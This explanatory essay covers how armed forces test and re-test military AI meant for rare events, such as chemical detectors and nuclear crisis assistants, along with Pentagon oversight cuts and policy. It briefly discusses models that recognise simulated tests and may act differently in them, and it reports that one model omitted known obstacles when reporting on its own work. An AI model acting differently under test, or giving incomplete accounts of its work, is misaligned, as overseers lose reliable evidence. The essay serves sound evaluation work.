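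A simulated nuclear crisis is particularly easy to recognise. The countries may have names like Alpha and Beta, the whole history of their quarrel fits on two pages, and the reports contain no irrelevant material or clerical mistakes. Even a perfect imitation would be suspicious, because almost every nuclear crisis in a model's training data was history, fiction or an exercise. For the same reason, a model might mistake a real crisis for another exercise and try to win it as if it were a game.

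Testers can measure part of the effect of test recognition by running two versions of the same crisis, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as many of those signs removed as possible. If the model recommends an immediate strike in 2 of 200 runs with the signs and 14 of 200 without them, recognizing the test probably affects its recommendations. If the two rates are the same, either the model behaves consistently or it recognized both versions as tests.

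### More realistic tests and narrower uses

One remedy is to build tests from real material. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. A headquarters could similarly take a month of its real messages, including duplicates and routine complaints, and insert a simulated crisis. This is the same approach as adding simulated nerve agent to recorded air, but it is more difficult because a crisis would change almost every message that followed. An AI agent with access to the news would also quickly find that no newspaper had mentioned the crisis. Testers would have to simulate the news as well or cut off the agent's access to it, which may itself look suspicious.

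Another approach is to run the assistant silently alongside the real staff. It receives the same messages as they do and drafts advice that only the testers see. Because the inputs are real, they contain far fewer signs of a test. The assistant's memory also builds up as it would in service. After several months, testers can check the drafts for invented facts, missed reports and needless alarms, and compare them with what the staff did. The staff may have been wrong, so experts should review the disagreements without knowing which advice came from the assistant.

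Silent running has the same limitation as the chemical detector's quiet days. It may provide thousands of routine reports but only a dozen tense incidents, such as an unexpected missile launch, and none of those would be a nuclear crisis. If the assistant made no serious mistake in 12 such incidents, and they were independent, its failure rate in similar ones could still be as high as 22 per cent. Testers also can't learn whether the staff would trust the advice too much, because the staff never see it.

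The armed forces can also limit what the assistant does. It might only summarise incoming reports, linking each sentence to its source, and have no means of sending orders or recommending strikes. Testers could then check its summaries against the reports, and staff could spot mistakes more easily. The armed forces would lose some of the speed that makes such tools attractive, but testers would no longer have to judge whether the assistant's strategic advice is good, which nobody can do.

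Even a summary can do harm by leaving something out. Mowshowitz relays findings that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. A commander who does not know that a radar has failed may take the lack of warnings as evidence that no missiles are coming. Testers should therefore hide a few such facts among hundreds of routine reports and count how many the summary includes.

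## What does re-testing every month catch, and what does it miss?

Before the air force bought the chemical detector, testers tried one version of its software on air from three bases. Two years later, the detector may have newer software, an old sensor and a diesel generator running beside its air inlet. The original test result is then weaker evidence about the detector now in use. Armed forces can update the evidence through re-validation, which means testing a system again while it is in service. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) advises the Pentagon to treat AI testing as a process that runs from the start of a system's life, rather than as a single event.

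### Why a passed test ages

Software updates are the most obvious cause of changes in a detector's performance. Engineers might retrain the detector on winter air to reduce its false alarms and not notice that it has become worse at detecting one of the four agents. The Department of Defense guidebook says to expect continuous retraining of learned models, and calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". After a deliberate change, testers may have to update the datasets and performance measures, then validate and accredit the model again.

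Performance can also change while the software stays the same. Sensors lose sensitivity with age, and a replacement may respond slightly differently from the original. A new heating plant changes the air the sensors sample. An opponent may develop a new agent, or start spreading an old one by drone. A new crew may not know what to do when the alarm sounds, or may have heard from the previous crew that the alarm is usually wrong.

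AI agents with memory can undermine what Richard and colleagues call "evidence currency", the assumption that test evidence stays valid until someone changes the system. Suppose the crisis assistant noted in March that one radar often reports false tracks, and by June it leaves that radar out of its summaries. Its version number is the same, so nobody re-tests it, and the official records still describe the system that passed. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence current but make the assistant less useful.

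Sometimes a system stays the same and only people's knowledge of it changes. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines autonomous drones that kill civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from one angle, triggers a software fault. The fault was there from the start, but careful testing missed it. Most rules that call for a new review apply only when someone modifies a weapon, so they would not require one here, although the old review is clearly no longer reliable.

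### One monthly cycle

Suppose the air force decides to re-test the chemical detector every month. The details are invented, but the cycle might go like this:

1. The testers record the version of the software, its settings, and the age and serial number of the sensor.
2. They collect the month's live background data, about 43,800 air samples, and look for changes in the readings. They also find out what caused each false alarm.
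3. A technician releases a measured puff of a harmless stand-in at the air inlet.
4. Intelligence analysts report any new threats, such as a drone that sprays agent, and engineers turn them into scenarios.
5. The testers run a fixed set of old attacks and 300 newly drawn ones, which they insert into the month's recorded air.
6. They compare the results with a baseline, the scores from the test that the detector originally passed.
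7. The commander decides whether to keep the detector as it is, restrict its use, have it repaired or go back to an earlier version.

The puff of gas is needed to reveal a blocked inlet. The simulated attacks would not reveal one because they go straight to the software, and quiet recordings would not reveal one either.

The new recordings can reveal problems that the old ones could not. If the diesel generator arrived in April, the detector might catch 95 per cent of simulated attacks in March's air but only 88 per cent in April's. The commander could restrict the detector to hours when the generator is off, or move the inlet. If the software was also updated in April, re-running the attacks in March's air with the new version would separate the effect of the update from that of the generator.

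Going back to an earlier version of the software is quick, but it brings back the faults the update fixed, and the old software may not suit a new sensor. Rolling back an agent is harder, because restoring its old software leaves its new memory in place. Restoring the old memory too erases what the agent has learned since, and Richard and colleagues point out that copies of a mistaken belief may already have spread to other agents.

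### What passes every month

In the chemical detector's monthly tests, only the data from attack-free air is fresh, though developers may say that they test on fresh data every month. The new attacks come from the same simulator as the old ones, so a year of tests adds 3,600 attacks that share its errors. A detector that catches 95 per cent of these simulated attacks but only 70 per cent of real ones will pass nearly every time.

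New intelligence helps only if the simulator can represent it. Engineers can add a drone to the list of ways to spread an agent, but if nobody has measured how a drone's rotors disturb the gas, the new scenario relies on another guess. A sensible programme therefore re-tests the simulator too, though less often, perhaps by releasing harmless gas from a real drone once a year and comparing the measured cloud with the simulated one. When engineers correct the simulator, testers have to run the old version of the detector on the new attacks to get a new baseline. Otherwise they could mistake a harder test for a worse detector.

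Testers also learn little about the crew from a monthly test that involves only software. They could play a simulated attack through the crew's real displays without warning, but they would have to make sure that nobody outside the exercise mistook it for a real one, as people did at NORAD in 1979.

### How small a fall the test can notice

Suppose the detection rate on simulated attacks falls from 95 to 90 per cent. In a test of 300 newly drawn attacks, the detector will then miss 30 on average instead of 15. The actual number of misses varies by chance, so the testers need to decide how many should prompt an investigation. If they accept at most a 5 per cent risk of a false warning in a month when nothing has changed, they should investigate at 22 or more misses. The table gives the limits for other test sizes, assuming that the attacks are independent.

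| Simulated attacks | Misses that trigger a warning | Chance of noticing a fall from 95% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 86% |
| 300 | 22 or more | 95% |

A test of 50 attacks will miss this fall more often than detect it, so a good result is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Even the test of 300 has only about a 44 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 93 per cent.

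False warnings also accumulate. With a 5 per cent risk each month, the chance of at least one in twelve independent tests is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

Engineers who spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist may take the next warning less seriously. A stricter limit of 25 misses would reduce the yearly chance of a false warning to about 11 per cent, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting the fall to 86 per cent. It is better to respond to a warning by immediately running another 300 new attacks, and to call in the engineers only if the detector misses at least 22 again. The yearly chance of calling them in for a false alarm is then about 3 per cent, and the two tests together still detect the fall 91 per cent of the time.

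Testers who can run only 50 attacks a month can combine several months of results. If the detection rate falls to 90 per cent, six monthly tests judged separately have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one warning. But they also have a 21 per cent chance of producing one if nothing has changed. Adding the six results together and using the limit for 300 attacks gives the same 95 per cent chance of noticing the fall, with only a 5 per cent risk of a false warning. However, the testers have to wait six months for the combined result.

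A control chart is a graph of successive results with a limit that triggers an investigation. One kind, the cumulative sum chart, is good at detecting small, lasting changes. Each month, the testers subtract 18 from the number of misses out of 300 and add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero. They investigate when the total reaches 8. If the monthly misses are 19, 21, 20 and 21, none reaches 22, but the total goes from 1 to 4, 6 and 9, so the testers investigate in the fourth month.

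If nothing has changed, this chart gives a false warning about once every seven years, compared with once every 21 months for the simple limit of 22. But it is slower to detect a fall to 93 per cent, taking about three months on average, compared with a little over two for the simple limit.

When each run is slow, as in a detailed missile defence simulation, a sequential test can save time within the month. Testers check the evidence after every run and stop once it clearly favours one detection rate over the other. If the two rates are 95 and 90 per cent, one miss is about as strong evidence for the lower rate as 13 successes are for the higher. With a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, the test needs about 160 runs on average if the rate is still 95 per cent and about 130 if it has fallen to 90, roughly half as many as the fixed test needs.

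### Using the same attacks again

If the software hasn't changed and uses no random numbers, re-running the same attacks in the same recorded air will normally give exactly the same result, so repeating an old test adds no evidence. New evidence comes from the newly drawn attacks and new recordings.

After an update, however, the old attacks are very useful because testers can compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version catches 285 of 300 attacks and the new one catches 270, missing 18 that the old one caught and catching three that it missed. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Testers can also see what the 18 attacks have in common, which they couldn't learn from the two percentages alone.

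Scores on the old attacks become less trustworthy when developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose developers produce 20 versions that all have a true detection rate of 95 per cent, and that the versions miss attacks independently of each other. If they keep the version with the best score on the same 300 attacks, its score will be about 97 per cent on average. The detector will seem to have improved when it has not, even if nobody has cheated or seen the test data. This can also happen over 20 months if the developers submit one version a month and the air force keeps the best so far.

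The testers can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of attacks and then scoring it once on another. They need a reserve of unused cases, including recordings of real air from each season. In a list of lessons from its own test work, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office warns testers that they will almost certainly get the split between training and test data wrong the first time, and tells them to save some data for later (*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, 2024).

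Monthly re-testing can also miss a slow decline if testers compare each result only with the previous month's. Suppose wear on the sensor lowers the detection rate by half a percentage point a month, and engineers build this wear into the simulated readings. Each month adds only one or two misses in 300, which testers will not notice. After a year the rate will have fallen from 95 to 89 per cent without a clear warning. If testers compared each result with the original one instead, a test after five months would have about an even chance of giving a warning. Richard and colleagues warn that monitoring software that keeps updating its own baseline can miss a slow decline in the same way, and they recommend using a fixed baseline alongside the updating one.

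### Calendars, triggers and continuous monitoring

A month is an arbitrary interval. NIST (2026) collected the views of more than 250 people at three workshops on monitoring AI, mainly generative AI, after release. Participants asked how often to re-evaluate a system and whether to do it on a fixed schedule or in response to events. NIST lists both as open questions.

The main advantage of re-testing every month is that it can catch changes nobody has noticed, such as a worn sensor, a new source of fumes or an agent's altered memory. But if engineers install a faulty update the day after a test, the base will rely on it for a month, and the next test may still miss the fault.

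Tests triggered by a change are better for updates, because they can run before the new version enters service. *Continuous Test & Evaluation for AI-Powered Fire Control*, from the software company OptTek, describes software the company offers for testing the AI that directs missile defence weapons. Every time a programmer submits new code, the software runs a batch of known scenarios and compares the AI's behaviour with stored results that people have checked. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures on how many faults the software finds or misses.

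Triggers can cover more than software changes. Kwik quotes a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires a new senior review when a modified autonomous weapon goes beyond what the earlier review approved. The reasons can include substantial changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures its users expect. Belgium also re-evaluates a weapon when relevant new information appears after its legal review, which would cover a newly discovered fault in an unchanged drone. But any trigger depends on somebody noticing and reporting the change or new information.

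Continuous monitoring is the quickest way to find a sudden fault. If the detector's readings go flat at noon, software can alert the crew within minutes, whereas the monthly test might be four weeks away. But monitoring can measure performance only when the right answers are available, and NIST reports that these are often late, expensive or missing for systems in service. For the chemical detector, monitoring can count false alarms but not missed attacks, and a change in the readings may be harmless.

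Even false alarms are hard to monitor at a single base. The detector gives only 0.44 a month on average, so the testers might investigate if there are three in a month. If the rate tripled, they would have only a 15 per cent chance of noticing in any one month. If it tripled across ten detectors on similar bases, and the testers investigated when the monthly total reached nine, the chance would be about 91 per cent.

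For agents, Richard and colleagues describe combining testing with monitoring. The armed force keeps an exact copy of the agent as it was when it passed, including its original memory, and periodically gives the copy some of the inputs that the working agent receives. If the two start to give different advice, the memory is a likely cause. Testers first need to know how much two identical copies differ by chance. They also have to decide whether a difference is a fault, because an agent that has learned about a broken radar ought to give different advice.

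The three approaches catch different faults, so a programme for the chemical detector would reasonably use all three. Software would monitor the readings continuously, every update would have to pass a test on the old attacks before installation, and the monthly test could catch faults that the other two had missed.

### The Pentagon's rules for systems in service

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI requires testing to continue after a system enters service. It leaves most of the details to each programme:

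- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system, which has to identify changes in its design or surroundings that may call for more operational testing. It also has to list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change.
- The programme manager must write a maintenance plan that includes the criteria for new tests and reports.
- Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and what testing follows. They also have to track versions of the model and its data.
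- Test organisations must make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly. They must also support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual sets no re-testing interval, monthly or otherwise. That is sensible for a document that covers everything from missile defence to office software, but a programme could comply while using triggers so loose that they almost never require a test. For example, a rule to re-test after "significant" drift has little effect until someone sets a numerical threshold.

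### Expiry dates and lessons from operations

Some proposals would make old evidence expire unless someone renews it. Richard and colleagues recommend that armed forces deal with what they cannot test by setting conditions under which the evidence expires and naming someone responsible for each condition. The armed forces then have to decide repeatedly whether to field an agent.

For the chemical detector, the laboratory result with real agent might expire after two years, or sooner if a technician replaces the sensor. The simulated result might expire with each software update, and the false alarm rate might expire when the base changes its heating fuel. When a result expired, a named officer would have to renew it, accept the risk in writing or restrict the detector's use. Without such a rule, the easiest thing is to leave the old result in the file, and nobody has to take responsibility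 for relying on it.

An expiry date is partly a guess. Testers will rush through re-tests as a formality if the date is too early, and old evidence will still look approved if it is too late. Tying expiry to measured changes avoids some of these problems, but Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much an agent's behaviour must change before its owners should re-test it, roll it back or retire it.

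They also describe a method that medical device regulators already use to avoid a full review after every small change. The developer agrees in advance on a limited range of modifications and how to test them. For example, the air force might approve monthly adjustments to the chemical detector's alarm level within a narrow range, as long as the detector passes the fixed set of attacks after each one. Anything outside that range would need a new review.

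Kwik proposes that armed forces also learn systematically from operations. Legal reviews of AI weapons would stay provisional after the weapons enter service, and reviewers would collect data from each deployment instead of waiting for complaints. In the drone example, reviewers might ban the drones from regions where people wear the clothing that causes the drones' errors. Such a change would probably take more than a month, so commanders would also have to monitor the results of their own operations and respond sooner. Kwik presents this as good practice that goes beyond what the law clearly requires.

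Monthly re-testing suits drones that fly every day much better than systems built for rare events. If a drone fault harms people in the first week, fixing it can at least prevent more harm in the second. A homeland missile warning system may face only one real attack, and if it fails, there may be no chance to apply the lessons. Its operators can still learn from false alarms, exercises and regional wars, but these mostly reveal faults other than a failure to recognise a mass attack.

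### What frequent testing costs

Frequent re-tests may cost too much. Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, warn that re-testing a system every time its models change may be "expensive, infeasible or impractical". According to the Department of Defense guidebook, programmes normally cut back test teams, tools and facilities once a system enters service, but will need to keep funding them if the system uses AI. Workshop participants told NIST that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that people who can do it are hard to hire.

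Pomales and colleagues suggest automated testing, which is a good remedy for software. If each simulated attack on the chemical detector lasts half an hour, 300 of them contain 9,000 air samples, which the software could process in a few minutes. Running the same 300 attacks with the real sensor would take more than six days, and the detector could not protect the base during that time. Tests with live crews, nerve agent in a chamber or missile interceptors cost far more, and automation does little to make them cheaper, so the test that is affordable every month is the one that depends most on the simulator.

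The air force can save money by matching the frequency of each test to the fault it is meant to find. If the base is attacked once in 50 years on average, the chance of an attack in any given month is 1 in 600. If the detector doesn't work at all that month, the chance of missing an attack that a working detector would have caught is about 1 in 630. If its detection rate has only fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, that chance is 1 in 12,000. A quick daily check with a puff of harmless gas is therefore probably more useful than a larger monthly simulation.

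This changes in a crisis. If intelligence puts the chance of an attack this month at 10 per cent, the fall to 90 per cent adds a 1 in 200 chance of missing an attack, and a dead detector adds almost 1 in 10. The commander then has good reason to bring the next full test forward, preferably using a spare detector so that the base's own stays in use.

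## Who decides that the testing is enough?

The commander of an air base can bring a test of the chemical detector forward, but other people decided long before that the detector was good enough to buy. In a large American programme, five parties share that decision:

| Who | Part in the decision |
|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system and tests it first |
| Programme office | Buys the system, sets the schedule and pays for much of the testing |
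| Service test agency | Plans and runs the operational test, and accredits the simulators for it |
| The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) | Approves the test plan, judges whether the test was adequate, and reports to Congress and the head of the department |
| Fielding authority | Decides whether the system enters service |

DOT&E oversees only programmes that are expensive, attract interest from Congress or senior officials, or provide a critical capability. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has entries on two real detectors, one for chemical agents and one for biological agents, so the invented detector would probably qualify too.

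DOT&E can refuse a test plan. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 plans for individual tests and 28 overall test strategies, and rejected one of each. In both rejected cases, there were too few resources to validate the simulators. But DOT&E cannot keep a system out of service. By law, a major programme may not go into full production until the office has reported on its operational test, but the report does not have to be favourable. A fielding authority may reasonably accept a flawed detector if the base would otherwise have none, and the independent report is there so that the authority knows about the flaws.

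### Why independence matters more for rare events

Buyers of a drone that can't recognise vehicles in snow will find out in the first winter, but buyers of the chemical detector may never find out that it misses attacks. If the detector would miss 30 per cent of real attacks, an attack happens once in 50 years, and the programme manager stays in the job for three years, the chance that it misses a real attack in that time is about 3/50 × 0.3, or 1.8 per cent. A delay for more testing is certain to come up at the manager's next review, so even an honest manager could easily settle for a weak test.

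Independent testing matters most for the detection rate, because nothing outside the test programme is likely to correct an inflated figure. It matters less for false alarms, because crews will complain about them whoever runs the tests.

Testers also need enough influence to be heard. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, doubted that the Air Force's own test agency would "have the clout" to get a problem fixed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he said that DOT&E's annual report works because the press covers it and Congress pays attention. That kind of support could have helped the evaluators who came under pressure to approve Patriot's software after 2003.

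Independent testers are also biased. People blame them when a system they passed goes wrong, but rarely when more testing leaves soldiers with old equipment for another year, so testers may ask for more testing than is worthwhile.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office then had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. He wrote that these got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He gave officials seven days to end the office's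 support contracts and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the effects a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June, concludes that the changes reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract for managing the data had stopped. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 authorised civilian posts. According to GAO's staffing figures, the group for space and strategic warfare had nine, up from three the previous June.

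The oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173, but the cuts explain only part of the fall, because some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended. The reorganisation also closed two directorates that matter for rare events. One covered missile defence, space and networked systems, and the other covered emerging technologies and policy, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). New units for cyber and space took over part of the work.

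Another gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for buying new weapons. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route. Its staff worried that the armed forces could use the route to avoid operational tests.

Much of this evidence comes from the staff of the office that was cut, who have an interest in the outcome. As Military Times points out, the auditors found a risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. Nerve agent detectors and homeland missile warning systems are so rarely needed that it could take decades before the lack of such a case was evidence that they had been tested enough.

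DOT&E's own figures show no collapse in test adequacy so far. In fiscal 2025 it judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, much as in the previous nine years. But that fiscal year ended only four months after the memo. The office lacked enough data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 system evaluations.

The public may now see less of this work. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of missile defence simulators comes from those reports. The signatories asked the department to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also noted that Congress had since required the department to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties.

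### The 30-day criterion and the power to waive rules

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. This gives vendors a strong reason to promise delivery within a month and the department a strong reason to accept, although the strategy does not order commanders to field every new model that quickly or cancel any particular test.

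The strategy also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy calls for the department to remove "blockers" to a list of items, including data sharing, testing and hiring. This could mean that officials should remove obstacles to testing or that they should treat testing as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second reading.

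The board cannot waive DOT&E's legal duties, but in principle it could waive the rules that testers need most when they have no real events to test on. These rules require testers to keep an independent test set, say which data are synthetic and accredit their simulators, and they are in the department's own manuals and instructions.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has four "pillars", one of which is faster adoption and another assurance, meaning that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Among other things, it:

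- gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons;
- gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI;
- called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money;
- told agencies to make sure that no company can materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

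The last of these helps testers, because a test result means little if the vendor can replace the model the following week. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum as an important step.

### The case for speed and the case against

Officials argue that slow testing is itself dangerous because, while testers examine a new model, forces have to fight with an old one, perhaps against an opponent who did not wait. The strategy describes military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth made the argument more generally in a November 2025 speech, saying that the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Breaking Defense's *Hegseth presses defense execs to move faster* (2025) reports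 that he was willing to buy "the 85% solution" and improve it over time. Under the strategy, operators try AI tools in the field, and developers get their feedback within days.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has published a similar case for accepting more risk in acquisition, with the caveat that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new weapons work.

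Critics answer that a month is too short to learn how a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that so short a deadline also defeats the purpose of moving quickly, because operators will stop using a tool whose failures surprise them. They write that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks, and that no office in the Pentagon can independently test generative AI on the scale required. They attribute the one-month deadline partly to NSPM-11, but it comes from the January strategy and does not appear in that memorandum.

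Their point about capacity has good support. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI in the department and finds that the AI office has trouble staffing its work on responsible use. In February, the team doing that work had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Congress had also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for AI, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the department had missed all three deadlines by August.

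Another critic, in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, objects that the department measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. This is slightly overstated, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But neither measure works for a system built for an event that may not happen for decades. A missile warning tool may be switched on all day, and so score perfectly for usage, without ever facing an attack. Because chemical attacks are also rare, the chemical detector's developers could not improve an 85 per cent solution by learning from the attacks it missed.

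### What would decide between them

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of the delay has little to do with testing how well a system works. Kane and Chaudhry report that it can take 12 to 18 months to certify that software is secure enough for a government network. They want to speed this up by granting provisional approval and then monitoring the software continuously. They would not relax the separate check of whether the system does what its vendor claims. If most of the waiting is for security approval and contracts, the department could save months without shortening that check.

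Nobody has published a good estimate of how long the check itself should take for a military language model. The time depends on what testers have prepared. Suppose they want to put the crisis assistant through 100 simulated crises, 149 times each, to catch rare but disastrous advice. If each of the 14,900 runs takes ten minutes and 50 can go at once, the computing takes about two days. If five experts then read 1,000 of the transcripts, spending half an hour on each and working seven hours a day, they need almost three working weeks.

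This would just fit into 30 days if the scenarios and experts were ready on the day the vendor released the model, but it would leave no time to correct a fault and test again. Running the assistant silently beside the real staff takes several months, so it could not fit. A 30-day schedule is possible for a tool that summarises reports, if a well-staffed test team is waiting for it, but not for one that advises on nuclear strategy.

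How long a fault would stay hidden matters at least as much. Suppose the chemical detector in service catches 90 per cent of attacks and a new version should catch 95 per cent. A test would take one month. There is a 10 per cent chance that the new version has a fault and catches only 50 per cent, in which case the test would reveal it and the base would keep the old version. If there are *r* attacks a month on average, fielding the new version without the test prevents

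0.9 × 0.05 × *r* = 0.045*r*

missed attacks during that month. But if the fault would stay hidden for *T* months, skipping the test also causes

0.1 × 0.40 × *r* × *T* = 0.04*rT*

missed attacks. The two are equal when *T* is about 1.1 months, however common attacks are. A unit that is attacked every day would probably notice the fault within a week, so it should take the new version at once. On a base that is attacked once in 50 years, the fault might stay hidden for two years. Skipping the test would then cause about 21 times as many missed attacks as it prevents.

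The officials' argument is therefore strong for drones in a war and weak for systems used only in rare events. A monthly re-test would shorten the time a fault stays hidden, but it needs much the same scenarios and staff as the test the department skipped.

The 10 per cent chance of a fault is an assumption, which could be replaced with a measurement by recording how often tests of updated models find serious problems. Serious problems are common in weapons generally. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective. Over the previous nine years it found 89 of 167 effective. These were mostly new weapons of many kinds, though, and an update to a working detector should fail less often.

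The department could also test faster without testing less. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the department's test policies for the main acquisition routes largely lacked practices that support quicker delivery, such as involving testers early. By August 2026, the department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* describes acquisition reform plans to allow continuous updates to systems in service and to let programmes replace components without requalifying the whole system. Skipping requalification is sensible for a new battery. If the detector gets a new sensor, however, it should at least go through the chamber tests again, because the sensor could change its response to nerve agent.

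### Rules outside the United States, and what the rules leave out

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI. It applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, and requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, so that every system has a named person who answers for it. But that officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, whereas DOT&E is outside the armed services and reports to Congress.

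NATO leaves approval to its members. Its 2021 principles for responsible use call for testing throughout a system's life, within explicit and well-defined uses, but they do not mention rare events or synthetic data. In 2024 the allies also set a goal of developing an alliance-wide approach to testing AI.

Treaty law also requires many countries, including Britain and Belgium, to review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. When the Department of Defense issued the 2023 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, it explained that senior officials must review such weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapons are exempt. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not set specific testing procedures for AI. Weapons review rules may not apply to a chemical detector or a missile warning tool, because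 neither is a weapon, even though their mistakes could lead to the use of weapons.

The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI is the American document that deals most directly with rare events and synthetic data. A companion manual covers simulators. The January strategy includes a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation but does not mention validating the simulators. NSPM-11 does not mention synthetic data or rare events, but it defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". The officials who write the standard test methods the memorandum calls for could use that definition to require tests of rare events.
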